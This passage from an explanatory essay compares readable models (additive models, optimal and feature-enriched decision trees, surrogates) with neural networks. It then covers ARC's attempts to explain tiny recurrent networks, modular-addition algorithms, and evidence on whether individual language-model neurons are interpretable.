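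For tables like these, the gap has almost vanished, but the additive model that closed it isn't small. It had an average of 2,278 components on the real datasets, a count that grows with the lookup tables behind its curves. A person would see curves and heat maps, which are easier to take in than 2,278 separate components. Two more compact models, with roughly 100 components each, trailed the best ones by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points on average. Even these are far larger than the apartment-price model with eight weights, and people were worse at predicting that model's output than the output of a model whose weights they couldn't see. The accuracy results therefore support additive models much more than they support models small enough to write on an index card.

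Interactions between features account for part of the remaining gap. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* compares plain additive models with XGBoost, another program for boosted trees. Letting a feature's curve depend on a small tree of conditions closed a median of 37% of the gap when predicting numbers and 31% when predicting classes. On bicycle rental data, condition trees of depth two closed 62% of the gap. Trees of depth six closed 85%, but the average number of conditional effects a reader has to learn rose from 4.6 to 9.8.

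Tabular foundation models have joined boosted trees as strong competitors to readable models. They are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, and they can predict outcomes in a new table after being given some of its rows with known answers. Comparing a readable model with XGBoost alone may understate how much accuracy the readable model gives up. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses these networks to choose four pairs of features for an additive model. With these pairs, the explainable boosting machine had a better average rank than XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets. The overall gap between readable models and black boxes narrowed, but average ranks don't show how large it still is.

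A black box can help find a pattern while a readable model makes the predictions. Rudin and Grote both approve of using black boxes for discovery. GAMformer, a 2024 model described in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), goes further and directly produces the curves of an additive model. People can read these curves even though they can't read the network that produced them.

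### Finding the best small tree

Rudin blames much of the poor reputation of small models on the programs that build them. She writes that a greedy program might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The alternative is to search for the tree with the lowest possible score. The score is usually the same one that defines the Rashomon set. It adds a penalty of λ per leaf to the share of training cases misclassified. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf lowers the score only if it prevents errors on more than 1% of the training cases.

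Greedy training can miss the best tree. For each of 400 card payments, a hypothetical bank knows whether the payment was made abroad, whether the customer's phone was abroad, and whether it was night.

| Payment abroad | Phone abroad | Payments | Fraudulent | At night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 0 | 40 |

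A payment is fraudulent exactly when the card and the phone are in different places. But half of the payments made with the card abroad are fraudulent, and so are half of those made with it at home, so testing the card's location alone doesn't lower the Gini impurity. Testing the phone's location alone doesn't lower it either. At night, 60% of payments are fraudulent, compared with 40% by day, so testing for night lowers the impurity from 0.50 to 0.48. The greedy algorithm therefore tests for night first. A tree with a maximum depth of two can then test only one of the two locations on each branch, which doesn't help, and it makes 160 errors. A tree that tests the card's location and then the phone's makes no errors.

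Trying every possible tree would find this one, but with more features there are too many trees to try. A method called branch and bound avoids most of this work by building trees piece by piece, as TreeFARMS does, and dropping an unfinished tree once no completed version could beat the best complete tree found so far.

In the example with 1,000 loans, the tree without its employment test scores 0.20. Twenty leaves would add 0.20 to the score by themselves, so the program can ignore every tree with 20 leaves or more. Splitting a group adds at least one leaf, which raises the score as much as ten errors would, so a group with ten errors or fewer is never worth splitting. If an unfinished tree already has four completed leaves with 165 errors between them, it needs at least one more leaf, so its final score will be at least 0.165 + 0.05 = 0.215. The program drops it because that is worse than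 0.20.

The program can also count errors that no tree could avoid. If two borrowers have identical features but only one defaulted, every tree is wrong about one of them. The program can save its result for a group of borrowers and reuse it when a different order of tests leads to the same group.

CORELS uses this kind of search for rule lists, and found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. RiskSLIM, a related program, finds scorecards with whole-number points between −10 and 10, and takes a few minutes with a moderate number of features.

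Searching for optimal trees has mostly made models smaller, with little gain in accuracy. Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT, a program for optimal trees, produced considerably smaller trees than the greedy method, but took about a hundred times as long and was slightly less accurate. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, tested SPLIT, a faster, nearly optimal relative of GOSDT, on 26 datasets. Its best trees were right 80.3% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for CART, a greedy method. A coarse choice of yes-or-no features may account for some of the loss. DPDT, another program that looks beyond the next test, reached 86.2%.

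### Why raw pixels and words defeat small trees

A better search won't help if no good small tree exists. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), trees perform worse than neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features, because each test in a tree can use only one feature.

*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a DNA sequence contains the letters TATA anywhere. If each test in the tree can check only one position, confirming that TATA starts at a given place takes four tests, but confirming that it is absent takes many more. A sequence of 100 letters contains 25 non-overlapping blocks of four, and the tree has to find a wrong letter in each block to rule TATA out, so some of its paths need at least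 25 tests. In the experiment, CART did well on the training sequences once its trees were deep enough, but poorly on new ones.

Images have the same problem. A handwritten 7 moved two pixels to the right is still a 7, but many pixels change. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features, and a tree of depth ten tests at most ten of them for any one image. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but their meaning also depends on the words around them. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so a tree that tests only which words are present treats the two phrases alike.

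### Putting more into each test

One remedy is to give the tree better features. Huynh and colleagues' program, DEFT, has a language model write them as the tree grows. At each decision node, the language model receives a description of the task and the tests so far. It proposes features in words and writes code to calculate them. DEFT scores each feature on the sequences that reach the node and sends the scores back to the language model, which suggests improvements. After 20 rounds, the best feature becomes the node's test. One such feature is the share of the letter G in a stretch of 30 positions.

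The researchers compared trees of depth six or less with two kinds of neural network on three tasks. The first task was to predict where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA pauses. The other two were to recognise two kinds of DNA that help control genes. The table shows how often each model was right on new sequences.

| Model | Pausing | Promoters | Enhancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 75.0% | 79.3% | 67.4% |
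| DEFT | 86.9% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Convolutional network | 86.8% | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Transformer | 87.6% | 83.5% | 70.4% |

DEFT was about as accurate as the networks, although the enhancer results varied by around five percentage points between runs. On the pausing task, it was somewhat worse than the transformer at ranking sequences (0.912 against 0.942). This may be because a tree of depth six has at most 64 leaves, so it can give at most 64 different scores.

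As a different remedy, Upadhya and Cohen put a curve at each node. An ordinary test splits a feature's values at a single threshold, but theirs can send both very low and very high values left and everything in between right. To build such a test, their program uses a small tree to divide the feature's range into segments, then assigns each segment to a branch.

These trees were about one percentage point more accurate than CART trees of the same depth (86.2% against 85.1% at depth six). Allowing three branches per node raised their accuracy to 87.8%. Another version uses two features per node, so a reader would see each node as a two-dimensional map. On two datasets, depth-two trees of this type did about as well as depth-six trees whose nodes divide the map with a straight line.

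These methods can remove some complexity and move some into the nodes. Suppose a hospital wants to check the blood pressure of anyone whose temperature is below 36 °C or above 38.5 °C. An ordinary tree needs two temperature tests, and because they lead to different branches, it has to include the blood pressure test twice, for a total of four decision nodes. A tree with curves needs one node for temperature and one for blood pressure. The temperature node still contains both thresholds, but the blood pressure test is no longer duplicated. The saving would be larger if a long series of tests followed the temperature check.

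Some complexity disappears, but the tree's depth no longer measures how much is left. Three nodes with complicated maps may be harder to read than ten simple tests. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that their nodes can take more effort to interpret, and leave experiments with people to future work.

DEFT moves complexity from the tree into the code that computes its features. That is a good trade if the feature is something biologists already have a name for, such as a known sequence pattern. When Huynh and colleagues removed the language model's instructions to keep features simple and intuitive, the accuracy of a tree with a single test rose from 76.2% to 81.0% on the pausing task. The code also became more complicated by a standard measure based on its operators and variables. They did not measure how well biologists understood the code. Readers also need to check that each feature's description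 matches its code, because the tree uses only the code.

For images, Rudin suggests neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, much as the mammogram network does. One such network might identify a sparrow by how similar its head and throat are to typical ones. She reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but a neural network still calculates the similarity.

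### Imitating a larger model

If no readable model is accurate enough, the lender can train a surrogate. The lender runs the large model on many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a small tree to predict those outputs rather than the real outcomes. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's program for turning neural networks into trees, could also generate new inputs and have the network label them, so the tree didn't run short of examples at its lower nodes.

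The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity:

fidelity = (cases where the surrogate and the model agree) / (all cases tested)

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate agrees with the model it imitates. It differs from accuracy, because a surrogate can imitate a bad model perfectly. Fidelity can also be high for a surrogate that explains nothing. Suppose the lender's ensemble refuses 500 of 10,000 applicants. A tree that approves everyone agrees with the ensemble in 95% of cases but is wrong about every refusal, and the refused applicants are the people most likely to want an explanation. A tree that refuses 500 people, only 250 of whom the ensemble refuses, also has a fidelity of 95%. Reporting fidelity separately for approvals and refusals would expose both problems.

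The lender can check whether the surrogate is wrong about a particular applicant by running both models on her case. This weakens Rudin's argument about the 90%, because nobody has to guess which explanations are in the 10% that are wrong. But even when the two models agree, they may do so for different reasons. Mairhöfer and colleagues gave the same warning about rules extracted from forests.

In Rudin's example, journalists at the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call surrogates like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A surrogate may show that a model treats two groups differently, but finding out how requires access to the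 model itself.

Surrogates have a further difficulty when a model makes a series of decisions, as in a game. If a tree agrees with a network on 95% of moves and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it agrees on 100 moves in a row is about 0.6%. A single different move can also lead to situations the network never reached, so the tree has no training examples for them. VIPER, a 2018 method by Bastani and colleagues, deals with this by letting the tree play, having the network label the situations the tree reaches, and retraining the tree on them. It also gives more weight to situations where a wrong move would do more harm.

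Qian and colleagues, whose *Ms. Pac-Man* tree participants tried to follow in an experiment, trained their surrogate trees only on situations the networks had reached. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, two of the trees scored almost exactly as many points as the networks they stood in for. A third network always made the same move, so its surrogate was a single leaf that agreed with it every time.

In a lunar landing game, the surrogate that agreed with one network more often scored lower when it played by itself. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of situations, and a logistic regression did so in 73%. But the tree earned only 46% of the network's score, while the logistic regression earned 198%. The logistic regression's high score is no evidence that it works in the same way as the network.

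Qian and colleagues cut the trees in their diagrams to a depth of three so that people could read them, but calculated fidelity and game scores with the full trees. The published results therefore don't measure how well the shortened trees imitate the networks.

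## Why can a neural network with a few hundred parameters resist explanation?

Qian and colleagues trained trees to imitate game-playing networks, but the trees did not explain the networks themselves. Someone who wants to know how a network works has to read its weights, which can be very hard even when they all fit on one page.

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

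ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step, its neurons receive the new item and their own outputs from the previous step, so these outputs work as a memory.

A ReLU neuron is a little like a test in a tree, because it is on for some inputs and off for others. But a test such as "debt above 40% of income" uses a feature with a name and a unit, while most neurons respond to a mixture of other neurons' outputs. The size of a single weight means little by itself, because doubling every weight into a neuron and halving every weight out of it changes no predictions. In a recurrent network, the same weight is also applied at every step, and its effect depends on the earlier items.

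In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or learned numbers. ARC meant it as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large networks completely. The ones ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 3, 9, 5, the answer is the third position. Each network scores every position and picks the one with the highest score.

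With d neurons and sequences of n numbers, such a network has d weights for the incoming number, d² between the neurons and n × d for the scores. A network with two neurons and sequences of two numbers has 10 parameters, one with four neurons and three numbers has 32, and one with 16 neurons and ten numbers has 432. ARC believes it understands the 10-parameter network fully and the 32-parameter network more or less, but not the 432-parameter network.

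### Ten parameters

ARC's analysis of the smallest network led to a handmade version that is always right, and it is easiest to start there. All its weights are +1 or −1. At each step, its neurons P and Q take these new values:

new P = ReLU(number − P + Q)
new Q = ReLU(−number + P − Q)

Neurons P and Q both start at zero. The final scores are P − Q for the first position and Q − P for the second. If the sequence is 3, 1, P and Q are 3 and 0 after the first number, and 0 and 2 after the second. The scores are then −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position. For any two numbers x₁ and x₂, P ends as x₂ − x₁ if that is positive, and Q ends as x₁ − x₂ if that is positive.

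The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights aren't exactly 1. To find out how often it is wrong, ARC looked at the second position's score minus the first's, which should be positive whenever x₁ is larger than x₂. Each ReLU is linear as long as it stays on or stays off, so the possible pairs of numbers fall into six regions, and within each region the difference is

D = a₁x₁ − a₂x₂

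where a₁ and a₂ are positive numbers that vary from region to region. If we plot the pairs on a plane, the regions are wedges that meet at zero.

The correct answer changes on the line where x₁ equals x₂, and this line does not pass through four of the six regions. In those four, it is enough to check which of a₁ and a₂ is larger. In one of them, for example, x₁ and x₂ can both be positive, with x₂ well above x₁. Since a₁ is smaller than a₂ there, D is always negative and the answer is always right.

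The line runs through the other two regions, where the network would be perfect only if a₁ and a₂ were equal. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048, so its answer changes along a line that is very slightly tilted. Between the tilted line and the correct one is a sliver of about 0.014 degrees in each region, and the network is wrong inside these slivers. ARC draws the numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction on the plane equally likely. The predicted error rate is therefore the slivers' share of the full circle:

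1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

The predicted rate is very close to the one ARC measured by running the network. The prediction took only a few operations, whereas estimating the rate as precisely from random pairs would take tens of thousands of runs.

### How ARC grades an explanation

The predicted error rate is what ARC calls a mechanistic estimate, a figure for a network's performance derived from its structure instead of from trying it on examples. For ARC, explaining why a trained network performs well means producing such an estimate. The estimate can be crude. Before anyone looks at the weights of a network that chooses between ten positions, a reasonable estimate of its accuracy is 10%. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

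One approach is to compare the estimate with random sampling, allowing both the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat for small networks. If a network is right 95% of the time, running it on 10,000 random sequences typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. For the 432-parameter network, that takes about 29 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second.

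Sampling is much worse at finding rare failures. *ARC progress update* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Nobody could run the model often enough to see it happen, but someone who had found the three conditions inside the model could estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. In the same post, ARC also requires an explanation to be as helpful as sampling for answering a whole range of questions about the model. Otherwise, the correct accuracy figure alone could count as an explanation.

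ARC's other method, surprise accounting, gives an explanation a cost in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

A yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to go either way counts as one bit of surprise. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit, but an OR gate outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, so the total falls to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other, so for every input one of the two halves is true. Checking this takes 23 bits and leaves nothing to explain.

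For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four easy regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities, for a total of 40. Its standard for full understanding is that this total should not exceed the bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. ARC finds it plausible that 40 bits meets this standard, but has no exact figure for the optimisation. The count also depends on which alternatives seemed possible. For example, the OR gate counts as one bit only because AND was the single alternative.

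This standard is demanding, but ARC chose it partly because formal proof would be even harder. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between the parts of a network, including interactions that have no real influence on its behavior. When Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small network, shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. Someone making an estimate can assume that the parts don't interact until there is evidence that they do.

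### Where the analysis stopped

The 32-parameter network is right 98.5% of the time. ARC doesn't accept checking each of its linear regions as an explanation, because there are too many of them. But some regions are nearly mirror images of others, so one analysis can cover several. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling, though ARC is less sure that the analysis meets the standard for full understanding. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is right 99.99% of the time.

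The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time. Each of its 16 neurons can be on or off at each of ten steps. Most combinations of these 160 states can't occur, but far too many remain to check. ARC instead looked for neurons whose outputs have a meaning, and decoded five. The last column of this table shows their approximate outputs when the first four numbers in a sequence are 0.5, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7.

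| Neuron | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 2.0 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds neuron 2, or zero | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 1.3 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the number one step back | 1.3 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the number two steps back | 0.5 |

(If every number so far is negative, zero counts as the largest.)

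Neurons 2 and 4 were the way in, because they receive almost nothing from the other 14. After rescaling, their weights are close to 0, +1 and −1, which gives

new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4
new neuron 4 = ReLU(number − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

The values of two neurons add up to the largest number so far. Neurons 6 and 7 subtract the latest number from what these two hold, and neuron 1 combines all four.

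Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the example, neurons 7 and 1 give different values, so the number two steps back, 2.0, must be the largest. Neuron 1 also gives the second-largest number, 1.2, which is 0.5 more than the latest number. ARC extended this idea into a handmade network of 22 neurons that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It is right 99% of the time.

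The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be a copy of this design. ARC could not match most of them to the handmade neurons. Most of the 11 neurons it had not decoded have many strong connections, so no small group of them works in near isolation. The decoded weights are only close to 0, +1 and −1, and ARC had not worked out how the small differences from these values add up over ten steps. Without that, it could not derive the 95.3% from the weights. ARC says that doing so as efficiently as sampling would be a major breakthrough.

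### Would a small tree pass?

Reading the loan tree cannot show how accurate it is, because its accuracy depends on what borrowers do. A fair comparison requires giving the tree a task whose correct answers follow from the inputs, such as finding the smaller of two numbers.

Take a tree that tests whether the first number is positive and then whether the second one is. Each of its four leaves receives a quarter of the random pairs. When one number is positive and the other negative, the tree knows which is smaller and is always right. When the signs match, it has to guess and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

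¼ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 75%

The tree passes easily, since anyone can deduce this figure exactly without running it. It is also much worse at the task than the ten-parameter network, because each of its tests uses only one number and the task is to compare two. More tests would help, but the tree could only use a staircase to approximate the line where the two numbers are equal.

A tree is easy to check because it has exactly one region per leaf, and the model lists every leaf. A network's weights determine its regions, but the model doesn't list them, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A network with 432 parameters can therefore be harder to explain than a tree with thousands of leaves. The regions of a tree ensemble multiply in a similar way.

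Passing ARC's test doesn't mean a person understands the model, however. Given the probabilities of the inputs, a program could work out the accuracy of a tree far too large for anyone to read. *ARC progress update* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

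A weaker standard can therefore be enough for insight. A reader of the table above knows how a network can keep track of a maximum with two neurons, and can predict what neuron 7 will do if one of the numbers changes. That meets Räz's tests for grasping a function, though only for five neurons. This partial understanding was also enough to build a better network. But the reader still can't tell which sequences the trained network gets wrong, or why it fails on about one in twenty. The explanation may satisfy curiosity about how networks find maxima, but it provides almost no information for ruling out a rare and dangerous failure.

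### Replies and later work

Two readers attempted the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One described the signals reaching neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these signals, but closer to 95% in some subsets of the data. This reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this behavior and had not studied most of the other neurons.

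The other reader, Martin Keane, tried to describe the whole network. He found that switching off almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy, so the undecoded neurons matter too. When he set every number except the two largest to zero, the network was always right, which suggests that its errors come from interference by the other eight numbers. In his account, the network's memory moves along a spiral as it reads, and the position on the spiral shows how long ago the key numbers came. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, shows whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

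Jacob Hilton, the ARC researcher who wrote the post, asked whether Keane could use this to estimate accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step. This pattern was quite stable once a large number had arrived, and with the pattern fixed, the remaining steps combine into a single linear formula. Keane didn't produce an accuracy estimate. About six months after the original post, Hilton wrote that he knew of no other specific work on these networks and that the progress was "fairly marginal".

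ARC has done better with untrained networks. In May 2026, its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimated the average output of networks with random weights by following an approximate probability distribution through the layers, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

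A network with more than 300,000 random weights is easier to explain than one with 432 trained weights, so size can't be the main obstacle. When the weights are random, the many small influences on a neuron largely average out, and simple statistics describe the result well. Training creates particular dependencies between neurons, and an estimate that ignores them can be far off. ARC's method would need information about which dependencies to follow, and ARC hopes to get it by updating the explanation at each step of training.

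*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that mechanistic estimates can match any other kind, provided one knows how training arrived at the weights. If so, one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. The evidence so far falls well short of that. When ARC announced a contest for better methods in June 2026, it wrote that such estimates for trained networks remain challenging "even for tiny models". The contest is limited to random networks. In its second phase, whose deadline was 17 October 2026, the networks had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

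### One task, two algorithms?

Even a complete account of one network might not apply to another network trained on the same task. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. The networks placed the 59 numbers around circles, as earlier work had found, but seemed to use the circles in two different ways.

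In the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, the network adds the angles that represent the two numbers and converts the sum into the answer. This requires multiplying quantities from one input by quantities from the other. Some networks can do this with attention, a component that adjusts how much weight each input gets.

The Pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. On an ordinary clock, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. This takes an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The algorithm cannot distinguish the sums of opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as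 2 and 8 but a different sum. A network can get around this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, since numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%.

For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores, where w depends on how a circle spaces the numbers:

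Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a Pizza network less confident in its answer when the inputs are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in a network whose attention they had fixed to treat both inputs alike. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, the score for the correct answer depended much less on the distance between the inputs.

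Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that in both types of network, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as every fourth number, and the groups together leave only one. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined two of the networks published by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped the neurons by the circle they belong to and plotted each group's combined signals. Both networks produced the same flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

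This is strong evidence that the two networks handle their inputs in the same way at an early stage. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the final scores remain, so whether the networks share an algorithm depends partly on how much detail "algorithm" covers. Anyone can see that the two iris trees work differently but make identical predictions by comparing a few leaves, whereas it took years of specialist work to learn this much about networks that only add two numbers.

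Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that one design differs. When a network receives the two numbers side by side, rather than added or mixed first, its signals form a doughnut shape in four dimensions instead of a disc. A description of the disc would be wrong for this network, even though it does the same task.

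## Can the parts of a language model be read like the nodes of a tree?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the largest ones have more than a trillion weights. Nobody is going to understand them all, given that ARC could not fully explain a network with 432. But a person can learn something from one test in a large decision tree, as the Colorado judge did with District N. Researchers hope to learn from single parts of a language model in the same way, which only works if those parts have meanings of their own.

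Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each place in the list is called a channel. Attention layers copy information from the lists of earlier tokens to those of later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately and contain neurons much like those in smaller networks. Each neuron computes one number from the token's list, multiplies a fixed pattern of numbers by it, and adds the result back to the list. At the end, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

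### More concepts than neurons

One neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used this example to argue that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. A decision tree for loans would be just as puzzling if one of its tests combined heavy debt with a birthday in March.

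The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a network with two neurons might store three concepts. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, the network does this by giving each concept a direction almost at right angles to the others.

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
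|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Piano | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron detects a concept by multiplying the two outputs by that concept's row in the table and adding the results. For a picture of a cat, this gives 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero. So two neurons can represent three concepts. But if the picture shows a cat and a car, each registers at only half strength, so the arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. It works better in larger networks. With 1,000 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 0.03, compared with 0.5 here, so the network can represent far more than 1,000 concepts.

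It would also make the individual parts unreadable. If neuron 1 outputs −0.5, the picture may show a car or a piano, and any weight leading out of that neuron affects the network's response to all three concepts. Only combinations of neurons have a meaning, and nobody can tell from the weights which combinations to look at.

Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same. A network with two neurons doesn't need superposition to represent two concepts, but both neurons will still respond to both concepts if each concept's direction lies halfway between the neurons.

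Researchers who accepted the hypothesis turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal numbers as a much longer list of concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. People then read the second network instead of the first, which has some of the drawbacks of using a surrogate, because the concepts may partly be artifacts of the second network.

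### The case for reading neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire says that the early evidence for superposition was a misreading. He had helped find the circuit in Inception that first suggested the idea. A car detector in that circuit seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and he and his colleagues assumed that later neurons recovered the car from that combination. He now reports that nothing in the network uses the combination.

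Cammarata also retrained Inception with later architectural improvements that researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version's last layer, 99–100% of neurons were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original, which had the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as a single neuron for all kinds of cars where a larger network had several. If superposition explained the uninterpretable neurons, those in the smaller networks should have combined unrelated concepts instead.

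For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and estimates that about 90% of them have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job with offshoots, but someone who had not watched the neuron develop might well have counted two or three jobs.

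A fairer test is whether a short description lets someone predict what a neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since random text is seldom related to a given neuron's subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its outputs with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The result covers only strong outputs, roughly the top and bottom 3%, but these have most of the influence on later layers.

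Some neurons look incoherent only because researchers have focused on what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An earlier automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

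Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were more spread out. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

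The 1% is a share of occasions and Cammarata's 90% is a share of neurons, so we can't use one to confirm the other. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Even so, the three results together make a good case that many neurons have a meaning somebody can state, which Lipton calls decomposability. But knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't tell us every situation in which it will do so, which is a bit like knowing what a leaf predicts without knowing all the paths that lead there.

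Readable neurons can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text, without further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons does one prediction need?

Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons hardly matter at any given moment. Their model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the active expert neurons' outputs raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, by only 2.9%.

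The remaining neurons may still be far too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply.

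| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

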